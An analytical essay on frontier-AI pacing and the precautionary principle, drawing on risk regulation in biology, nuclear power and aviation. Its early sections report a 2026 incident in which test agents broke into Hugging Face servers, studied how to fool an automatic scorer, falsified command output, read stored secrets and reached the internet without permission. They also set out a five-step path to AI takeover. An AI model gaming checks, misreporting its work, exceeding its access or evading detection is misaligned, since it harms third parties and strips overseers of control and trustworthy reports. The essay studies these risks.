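Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of a team's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The team then works about 1.6 times as fast, and even instant coding would raise this only to about 1.7. To double the team's speed without more staff or chips, AI would have to take over at least half of the team's work.

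If AI doubled Anthropic's speed, that would therefore be more impressive than AI's share of the code. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of a recent acceleration, but an AI company's speed is hard to measure, and companies have also been adding compute.

The formula also allows for a sudden acceleration. When AI can do 90 per cent of the work, the remaining tenth limits the speed-up to a factor of ten. At 99 per cent, the limit is a hundred. Progress could look fairly ordinary for a long time and then jump as the last human tasks disappeared, which is what the signatories of the July letter fear. But the last tasks may never disappear, or the supply of chips may limit progress. A modest speed-up today is consistent with either future, so it is weak evidence of safety or danger.

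### The attack on Hugging Face

Amodei's other reason is the incident of July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some of the exercises may have been impossible, and that about 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from the hardest 22 per cent. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, for roughly 5 per cent.

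METR and Redwood Research read the agents' messages and written reasoning and found that most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the agents had worked out within hours how to cheat on any of the exercises, but then mistakenly concluded that the scorer would disqualify them for it. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others, and many experimented with falsifying the record of what they had done.

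The actual damage was limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, downloaded four private code repositories, and saw some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets its users rely on. The agents also reached a customer of Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, and an account at a service that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its own customers' data, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). Inside OpenAI, however, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool meant to detect intruders.

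The oversight failures were worse than the damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board about a month before the first alarm. The team had also seen agents reach the internet without permission. When the alarm came on 27 June, the staff on duty traced it to the agents and decided that the test could continue. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. OpenAI took three more days to find evidence that its own agents were the intruders.

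OpenAI also found that it had partly taught the models to behave this way. In some training exercises, the proper tools were missing or broken, and agents that found an illicit workaround still received a reward. The company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

Anthropic and Meta also said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Amodei calls Anthropic's incidents similar but less severe, and blames them partly on faulty training environments that the company had failed to filter out. These reports show that the problem occurs at several companies, but we can't work out how often it occurs without knowing how many tests went as planned.

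### From a failed test to a catastrophe

These incidents are strong evidence for the argument's first premise. A leading developer lost track of what hundreds of its own agents were doing, and its staff misjudged the warnings they did see. The evidence for the second premise is much weaker, and people who have studied the attack closely interpret it differently.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They falsified the output of commands in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, but every case the investigators saw was an obvious trial run. OpenAI had also relaxed the usual safeguards for the test. One reader of an essay on the attack asked why the company had not just disconnected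 the machines from the internet. If that would have worked, the attack is stronger evidence of OpenAI's carelessness than of the limits of what a careful laboratory could contain. But customers want agents that work on the internet, so companies cannot rely on disconnecting them for ever.

The essay was by Ajeya Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and she reaches a far more alarming conclusion. Cotra, one of the investigators, thought that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover when she compared it with the cheating of six months earlier. She expects that agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. From there she describes a possible path:

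1. Agents establish the hidden presence.
2. They weaken the systems that might detect it.
3. They draw newer and stronger models into the group.
4. The company hands over more and more of its work, until the group controls the development of its successors.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those systems, and the group seizes power.

Cotra's "50%" is an impression of how far along the path events have gone, not a probability, and nobody has a scale for measuring that distance. The path also has many steps. If there were five, and each had an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of completing the path would be about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent per step, it would be about 3 per cent. The July attack gives some information about the first two steps and almost none about the rest.

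But she has a good answer to Carreira. The tricks the agents developed against the scorer would also have misled a person reading the same logs. Agents trying to fool people might have hidden their work far better, and the public might never have received such a clear warning. The agents' lack of malice is also not very reassuring, since they still broke into another company's servers.

Amodei's own forecast is much less severe than extinction. He worries that within 6 to 12 months of his essay, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, but people could recover from it. To destroy humanity, AI systems would also need to gain power over the physical world and keep it while people tried to take it back. The events of July didn't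 test whether they could do this. But a disaster on the scale of Amodei's botnet may be reason enough to support pacing, even for someone who doesn't believe AI will cause extinction.

Better investigations could narrow the disagreement. METR and Redwood could examine only the agents' behaviour and reasoning during a single week, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of the company's safeguards. METR has since called for independent inquiries into the causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would try to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and, more importantly for the argument about catastrophe, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

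### Objections from both sides

Some doubt the motives of those calling for restraint. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a race costing billions to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that a spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused American organisations of "fearmongering". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was more moderate. He supported independent evaluators but also wanted companies to spread AI's benefits faster.

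Outsiders have good reason to discount what AI companies say about the power of their own products, though a warning can be true even if the company profits from it. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence than any chief executive's essay, because the victim disclosed it before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and outside investigators then read the transcripts.

Others think pacing is far too weak. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. If he is right, most of Amodei's plan would come too late, because it depends on agreements that companies and governments have not yet made.

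In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, hopes the company's good practices will spread to its rivals, which he calls a race to the top. Zvi replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and that this behavior spreads too. He doubts that risk reports and audits would restrain a company that wanted to game them, and says evaluators embedded at AI companies have not received the full access the companies promised.

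Zvi also presses Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. In his November essay, Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A pause that included everyone would remove the first reason. The benefits would matter little if AI could not be built safely, so much of his case depends on his belief that it can. Zvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong.

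## What does precaution require, and how has it worked for other technologies?

People who want to move quickly could reverse Zvi's question and ask critics why developers can't build AI safely. Governments have argued for half a century about who has to prove what before a new activity goes ahead, mostly over pollution, chemicals and food. The precautionary principle is a set of related answers to that question.

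The precautionary principle came from West German environmental policy in the 1970s. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) reports that versions of it had appeared in at least fourteen international documents. The European Commission formally adopted the principle in February 2000. The United States never did, and US official John Graham said in 2002 that his government considered a universal precautionary principle mythical, "like a unicorn".

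### The weak form and the strong form

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It forbids states to delay cost-effective protection against serious or permanent environmental harm just because scientists are not yet certain of the danger. A government that signs it can still decline to act because a measure would cost too much or the damage would be minor. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that someone who takes no precautions complies fully, as long as they never mention scientific uncertainty.

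The standard example of the strong form is a statement by 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others who met in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives the text. The group wanted precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if scientists had not fully established cause and effect. They also wanted the proponent of an activity to bear the burden of proof, and the public to have a say in the decision.

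As Turner and Hartzell explain, the philosopher Neil Manson found that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts. The damage condition describes the feared harm. The knowledge condition sets how much evidence is needed that the activity could cause that harm. The remedy is the action to take if both conditions are met.

| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
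|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | No postponing of cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if some causes and effects remain unproven | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| "Prohibitory" version, quoted by Sunstein | Substantial harm | An uncertain potential for it | A ban, unless the proponent shows no appreciable risk |
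| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | Catastrophe | Bare possibility | Precautionary measures |

Proposals about AI also combine a feared harm, a standard of proof, and a remedy. The 2025 superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition without waiting for proof of the catastrophe its signatories feared. Amodei fears many of the same harms and doesn't wait for proof either, but he proposes a slower pace. We therefore learn very little about a policy from the label "precautionary."

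The Wingspread version is vague in all three parts. Turner and Hartzell ask whether a gardener who uses a little weedkiller threatens the environment. If any hint of harm counts as a threat, every activity needs precautions, but if only well-established harm counts, the principle excludes the uncertain cases its supporters wanted it to cover. "Precautionary measures" could mean giving up the activity, making an accident less likely, limiting the damage, or arranging in advance to repair it. An AI company could therefore claim to have taken precautions whether it cancelled a model or tested it for a week.

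The burden of proof is vague too, because who has to prove something matters less than how much they have to prove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that regulators can choose the standard of proof. It calls it a misconception that developers would have to prove safety with absolute certainty, which critics often assume and nobody could do. It also gives a practical reason to put the burden on the developer. A company that may sell its product until somebody proves harm has a reason not to investigate it, and requiring the company to show safety first gives it a reason to do so. This is a good argument in the case of AI, where the companies hold most of the evidence.

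### Does the strong form forbid everything?

Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle but considers it a truism, since people buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will burn down. Some people still reject it, though. In a 1998 survey he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure that it is a problem.

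His main target is the strong form, which he takes to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that this "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some possible risk. Approving a genetically modified crop may harm an ecosystem, but banning it may leave people hungry. For frontier AI, the strong form would forbid training the next model, because it might escape, and would also forbid a halt, because that might delay a cure or let a hostile state take the lead.

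Sunstein argues that many people think the precautionary principle gives guidance because they look at only some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, so the harms of a new technology bother them more than the benefits they would miss. They also worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Since July 2026, almost anyone can picture AI agents breaking into a company's servers, but it is harder to picture a drug that researchers failed to invent. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that the people who worry about AI are wrong, since a danger may be easy to imagine because it has just happened.

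Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein has attacked a version that hardly anyone holds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall says the objection works only if any risk triggers the principle and the dangers of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions mention serious harm, and the dangers are often very unequal. For example, a builder who gives up asbestos can use another kind of insulation.

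The reply is convincing for asbestos but less so for AI, because both sides of the AI debate can describe a catastrophe. Supporters of precaution therefore need a way to decide which catastrophe should count.

### Gardiner's conditions for planning for the worst

Maximin is a rule for choosing without probabilities. Someone following it chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule gives silly results if applied everywhere. Suppose a cautious option is worth 7 in one scenario and 6 in another, while a bold option is worth 15 and 5. Under maximin, the cautious option is better, because 6 is more than 5. But if the first scenario were 99 per cent likely, the cautious option would be worth 6.99 on average and the bold one 14.9.

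The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, would therefore use maximin only under four conditions:

1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that far-fetched threats don't count.

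Buying insurance fits these conditions well, because a family that insures its house pays a little every year and no longer risks losing everything. Gardiner thinks climate change fits them too, or at least that arguments about climate policy are often about whether it does.

Frontier AI meets the first condition, and human extinction plainly meets the third. The second is more doubtful, since a patient with an incurable disease cares a great deal about gains beyond a safe minimum. Cotra and Carreira's disagreement about how to interpret the attack on Hugging Face bears on the fourth.

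There is a further difficulty. Maximin favours restraint only if the worst outcome of restraint is tolerable. If one company stops and a less careful rival builds the same system, the worst outcome of stopping may be the same catastrophe, and maximin cannot choose between two options that are equally bad at their worst. It gives much better support to a worldwide halt that everyone obeys than to a halt by a single firm. (A related rule, minimax regret, instead compares how much people might wish afterwards that they had chosen differently.)

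### Steel's proportionality

The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to avoid paralysis by adjusting Manson's three parts to one another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also requires that a precautionary rule not recommend against its own remedy, and that people choose the cheapest remedy that passes this test.

A rule against any action that could conceivably cause a catastrophe can contradict itself. It would require a government to ban AI, but it would also forbid the ban, which could conceivably cause a catastrophe by, for example, leaving the field to a secret military project. Manson made a similar objection to the catastrophe principle by comparing it with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. For all anyone knows, a god might punish people who believe for that reason.

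Steel proposes choosing a safety target and then raising the standard of evidence just enough to remove the contradiction. If the government demands a plausible mechanism and some experimental support, it may find that the evidence of danger from AI meets the standard and the evidence of danger from a ban does not. It can then look for the least burdensome measure that reaches the target. If a short wait between models would be enough, Steel's rule would not support a moratorium.

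This is a sensible procedure, but it won't always produce an answer. If the evidence for both dangers is about equally strong, any standard of evidence that admits one will also admit the other. The government also has to choose the safety target itself, because Steel's rules don't specify how much risk to accept.

The European Commission's 2000 guidelines are close to Steel's approach. They call for measures that are proportionate, consistent with earlier ones, and based on an examination of costs and benefits. Sunstein considers them mostly sensible. He suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. California's SB 53, which mainly requires transparency, belongs in the middle of that scale.

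### Ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that the principle should apply only to risks of ruin, by which they mean irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system. They would leave ordinary dangers to cost-benefit analysis. Ruin is irreversible in the same way that a gambler who has lost all his money can't win it back, because he has nothing left to bet.

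Their first argument concerns repetition. If every step carries the same independent chance *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* steps is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each step carries a one in ten thousand risk, the chance of surviving a thousand steps is about 90 per cent. After ten thousand steps it is about 37 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero. People keep going because each step looks reasonable on its own. The argument applies well to AI companies, because each might judge its next model acceptably safe while everyone else bears the combined risk of all the models they build.

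But ruin isn't certain in the long run if the risk per step shrinks fast enough. Suppose the first model carried a 1 per cent risk and each later model carried half the risk of the one before. The total risk would stay below 2 per cent however many models followed. Developers who improved their safety methods quickly enough could in principle keep building models indefinitely without making ruin certain. But they would have to keep reducing the risk while the models became more capable, which raises it.

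The second argument is that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite, and any chance of it, however small, outweighs any finite benefit. But if a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction and a one-in-two chance are both infinitely bad, the argument gives no reason to prefer the first. It also fails if restraint carries any chance of ruin. Taleb and colleagues answer that some risks are practically zero, since life on Earth has survived an enormous number of natural variations over three billion years. We can accept this for a walk in the park, but not for international AI treaties, which have no such record.

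Taleb and colleagues are more persuasive in answering the common objection that forecasts of a danger are too uncertain to act on. They argue that greater uncertainty widens the range of possible outcomes, including ruinous ones, and that the chance of a good outcome doesn't make up for ruin, because people who don't survive can't benefit from it. So someone who distrusts every forecast about AI has less reason to be relaxed about its risks.

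"The Precautionary Principle," by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, exempts small-scale nuclear power from the principle because an accident does local damage and scientists have studied the dangers thoroughly. It applies the principle to genetically modified crops because the plants can spread and interbreed, and because farmers grow a few varieties over huge areas. It compares the argument that such crops would prevent famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty.

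Farmers have grown genetically modified crops commercially since the 1990s without causing a global disaster. Those decades of harvests are evidence against a large yearly risk. They can't rule out a tiny one, so Taleb and colleagues would be right to say that surviving a few rounds of Russian roulette doesn't make the game safe.

Frontier AI is more like the crops in Taleb and colleagues' paper than the power stations, because thousands of copies of one model may share the same fault. Taleb and colleagues suggest barriers that keep a failure local, so that people can learn from it. For AI, that would mean separating systems from one another, which OpenAI tried and failed to do in July.

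### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case against precaution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to a rule that nobody may try anything without first guaranteeing that it will do no harm. He argued that people discover most dangers, and most improvements in safety, by trying things. A society that blocks trials becomes poorer and knows less, so it copes worse with dangers that nobody foresaw. But he thought prevention made sense when people could predict a danger well and knew a safe way to avoid it.

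In 2004 the philosopher Max More turned this attitude into a rival rule, the proactionary principle. He wants to protect people's freedom to innovate, and he puts the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions. In his view, they should rely on science rather than popular fears, count the benefits a restriction would sacrifice, and keep restrictions proportionate to the danger.

More's advice about proportion is hard to distinguish from Steel's. But when the evidence is inconclusive, the proactionary principle would let the developer go ahead, whereas the Wingspread statement would require a wait. Since the evidence about the next frontier model is nearly always inconclusive, the choice of default may affect the developer's decision more than any later argument.

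Taleb and colleagues agree with Wildavsky in most areas of life, where they say progress has come from tinkering in which mistakes stayed small. They disagree with him about mistakes that could ruin everyone. His argument therefore applies well to a new coding assistant but poorly to a system that could take control of its own successors.

### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes for antibiotic resistance, or genes from tumour viruses, might escape from a laboratory. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards that matched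 the estimated danger, and that the riskiest experiments should wait.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this advice into guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as researchers found the dangers were smaller than they had feared. The general halt had lasted about seven months. Human insulin from engineered bacteria reached the US market in 1982, so the delay did not cripple the field.

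Precaution worked well here because the scientists named particular experiments, used the pause to design safeguards, and loosened the rules when the evidence improved. One safeguard was using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. AI developers have no safeguard as reliable, because a model works wherever someone can run it.

The biologists also had an easier task than AI companies would. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public money, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. The biologists also narrowed the task by leaving biological weapons and wider ethical questions mostly off the agenda at Asilomar. A comparable meeting on AI would have to deal with military rivalry and with investors who had already spent money on chips.

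### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The experiments that alarmed people made viruses more dangerous or easier to spread, so that scientists could learn how a pandemic might begin. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories that summer, the US government stopped funding new work of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS. It also asked researchers to halt existing projects voluntarily.

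The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH later made exceptions for 10 of them. It ended in December 2017, when the government replaced it with case-by-case review of experiments that might create a pandemic virus. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on dangerous gain-of-function work.

The 2014 pause shows that a government can act quickly when it pays for the research. It also shows how much a pause depends on how it defines the research it covers, since the NIH later exempted nearly half of the affected projects. The pause did not bind private laboratories or other countries, and private companies pay for most frontier AI.

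Three years without a laboratory-made pandemic are almost no evidence of whether the pause made anyone safer. If the paused research had continued, with a 1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic each year, there would still have been a 97 per cent chance of three years without one. Nobody can say how much useful knowledge the pause prevented either. Supporters and opponents of a halt to AI training would have the same difficulty judging its effects after it ended.

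### Late lessons and false alarms

The European Environment Agency published two collections of case studies, in 2001 and 2013, under the title *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. They describe how governments ignored or doubted early evidence about asbestos and other hazards, often for decades. In a chapter of the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for the opposite mistake, in which governments act against a danger that isn't there. Of 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, they found only four that were clearly mistakes of this kind. In most of the others, the danger was real, scientists were still unsure, or nobody had regulated anything.

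One of the four was the American swine flu campaign of 1976. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. This is a clear example of Sunstein's point that a precaution can create risks of its own. The saccharin case was much milder, since the main American precaution was a warning label.

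Steel argues from such cases that if people keep making the same kind of serious error, they should look for a way to correct it. He finds that governments have often acted too late, while the supposed cases of excessive precaution mostly involved cheap and reversible rules, or no rules at all. His explanation is that delay is likely when an influential group would profit soon from an activity and the harm is uncertain or far away. Both conditions fairly describe frontier AI, which gives us some reason to expect governments to be late again.

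Counting cases has limits, though, because one false alarm about a valuable technology might do more harm than ten about sweeteners. Decisions also shouldn't all require the same amount of proof. Another chapter from the European Environment Agency discusses using different strengths of evidence for different purposes. A regulator may need much less evidence to order a test than to close an industry.

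### Nuclear shutdowns in Japan and Germany

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors over the following 14 months and kept most of them closed for years. It burned more imported fuel, and electricity became more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that people used less electricity for heating as a result, which led to about 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. This estimate covers only 21 cities, with 28 per cent of the population. They concluded that the higher prices had caused more deaths than the accident.

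Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in April 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) found that coal power and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. It put the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from some 1,100 additional deaths a year due to air pollution. The version published in 2022 put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution.

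The deaths attributed to the nuclear phase-out are statistical estimates, but those estimates would have to be very wrong for the shutdowns to look like good safety policy. They are the best evidence for Sunstein's claim that precaution can cause harm that its supporters don't notice.

The reactor closures are weaker evidence against more careful forms of precaution. Taleb and colleagues had excluded small-scale nuclear power from their principle, and Steel would have asked whether the replacement was more dangerous. The reactors were also already running, so closing them was like taking AI away from the radiologists in the Swedish breast cancer trial, who would immediately detect fewer cancers. Delaying the next frontier model would let people keep using the existing ones, though it may postpone benefits that nobody can yet measure.

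### Selection effects

All these cases are hard to judge because a precaution that works removes the evidence that it was needed. If the biologists of 1974 had prevented an outbreak, the record would look just as it does now, and critics would say they had worried about nothing.

*Late Lessons from Early Warnings* draws its case studies from hazards that turned out to be real, so it can show that ignoring a warning may be disastrous, but not how often warnings are right. If scientists had raised a thousand early warnings, twenty case studies drawn from the correct ones would read the same whether a hundred or nine hundred had been correct.

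The review of false alarms started from examples that critics of regulation had proposed. It could not include technologies that companies quietly abandoned because they expected trouble from regulators, or that nobody tried to develop. The people who would have benefited from those technologies never learn what they missed. The harm from the nuclear shutdowns is visible mainly because power companies record their output and governments record deaths.

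The most serious gap in the historical record is existential catastrophe. Historians can study only disasters that somebody survived, so their cases cannot include the one Taleb and colleagues most want to avoid. The record is a reasonable guide to dangers where people could recover and change the rules, such as a botnet or a faulty medical system. But it would look much the same whether the risk of human extinction from a new technology were negligible or large.

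## How safe is safe enough in other industries, and do their limits fit AI?

Under Steel's rules, a government chooses its own safety target. Regulators of factories, reactors and aircraft have set such targets for decades, many of them as numbers, such as the highest yearly chance of death that a plant may impose on its neighbours. If one of these numbers suited frontier AI, developers and governments could adopt it rather than argue over a new one.

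### Inferring a limit from behaviour

In a 1969 article in *Science*, "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much risk people accept from technology. He assumed that a society finds a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of a familiar activity by trial and error. If so, accident statistics show how much risk people accept, without the need to ask them. Economists call this method revealed preference.

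Starr estimated each activity's chance of death per hour and its benefit in dollars per person. He separated activities that people choose, such as skiing, from those they can hardly avoid, such as using electricity. For similar benefits, people seemed to accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk when they had chosen the activity. The accepted risk also rose with about the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit raised the accepted risk about eightfold.

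The risk of an AI catastrophe would count as imposed under Starr's scheme, unless a government can consent to it on everyone's behalf. Choosing to use a chatbot despite its wrong answers is not consent to a company training a system that might escape.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, criticised the formulas Starr had drawn from his data. Starr's basic assumption, that society arrives at an acceptable level of risk by trial and error, is also doubtful. Workers who breathed asbestos for decades had not accepted its risks, because nobody had told them what the risks were. Trial and error takes time, and AI agents have been in wide use for only a year or two, so their accident record is weak evidence of what people would accept if they understood the technology.

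### Asking people

In *How safe is safe enough* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues tried the more direct method, which economists call expressed preference. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants also estimated how safe each would have to be for them to accept its risk.

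The participants generally thought existing risks were too high, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's belief that society had already found a good balance. They also saw little connection between how dangerous an activity was and how much good it did. But Starr was partly right about benefits, because at the levels of risk they considered acceptable, participants allowed more danger from activities they found more useful.

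Fischhoff and colleagues also asked about nine features of each risk, such as whether people could control it and whether scientists understood it. Dread and unfamiliarity accounted for most of the variation in the answers, and both helped predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. Nuclear power was both dreaded and unfamiliar. Almost forty years later, researchers repeated the study with a more diverse group of Americans and found nearly the same ranking of risks, though dread now had more influence.

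*Facts and Fears* (2009), a summary of later research by Paul Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, suggests that Starr's view of involuntary risks may need revision. People often dread and can't control the hazards they have no choice about, so their apparent dislike of imposed risks may partly be a response to dread and lack of control.

People often dread a hazard because it could kill many at once or harm later generations. These are sensible concerns, though a regulator who counts only deaths might dismiss dread as a mistake. Frontier AI would probably rank high for both dread and unfamiliarity, so a limit based on people's views might be much stricter than one based on accident statistics. But a survey of seventy-six members of one organisation isn't enough to set that limit for everyone else.

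### Three bands and the ALARP test

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, combines hard limits with a comparison of costs and benefits. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three bands. For a member of the public, the guideline figures are:

- **Unacceptable:** a chance of death above 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE would normally rule out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator could make it safer.
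- **Tolerable:** between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. People put up with the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided that the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.
- **Broadly acceptable:** below 1 in a million a year. HSE usually asks for nothing more, though operators must still take reasonable precautions.

For workers the upper limit is 1 in 1,000 a year.

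The duty in the middle band is called ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a plant exposes each of 2,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death a year, and a new valve would halve that risk for twenty years. The valve would prevent 0.2 deaths on average. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so the benefit is worth £200,000. If the valve cost £300,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably still require it, because a cost one and a half times the benefit isn't grossly disproportionate. If it cost £5 million, the operator would have a good case for refusing. Nobody has fixed the exact ratio, and HSE has acknowledged that the courts offer little guidance on what the test means.

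The upper limits rarely determine how much safety HSE requires. In 1999/2000 British construction work killed about 1 in 21,000 workers, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, below even the broadly acceptable level, but because the public cared about these deaths, HSE still pursued landlords who skipped safety checks. Most of the protection comes from ALARP and from good practice, which HSE expects whatever the risk estimate. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors but doesn't intend to change the framework's principles.

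This part of the British system would be the easiest to apply to AI. A factory owner has to put a guard on a dangerous machine even if nobody has calculated how many injuries it will prevent. OpenAI could likewise have separated its agents properly in July without knowing the probability that they would attack anyone. An AI regulator who borrowed only the figure of 1 in 10,000 would leave out the rules that provide most of the protection.

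HSE is also stricter about new exposures than existing ones. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if residents would face a risk above 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the general limit for the public. Refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs relatively little, and stopping an AI model before it is trained is similar.

### Reactors and aircraft

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted two numerical safety goals in 1986. For an average person near a nuclear plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. Accidents then killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans each year, so the first goal came to about 1 in 2 million a year.

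The idea is that a power station should add almost nothing to the risks people already face, but no calculation shows that the limit has to be 0.1 per cent. Many people in the industry thought 1 per cent was more appropriate. The goals aren't binding regulations, though they have influenced when the NRC requires improvements at existing plants.

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to work out each plant's risk by counting them. Instead, they estimate how often pumps, valves and operators fail and which combinations of failures would cause a disaster. These risk estimates can change a lot. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group that often criticises the nuclear industry, compares two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident, and later that it was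 only twice as likely. If estimates for well-studied machines can differ this much, we shouldn't expect a calculation about AI to be accurate enough to tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

Aircraft designers have an even stricter target. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines a catastrophic failure as one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Designers have to make every such failure "extremely improbable", which means a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour.

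The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how regulators arrived at this figure. The accident record, with about a tenth of accidents attributed to aircraft systems, gave four system-related accidents per 10 million flight hours. Regulators wanted an improvement, so they set a target of less than one. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

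(1 / 10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000.

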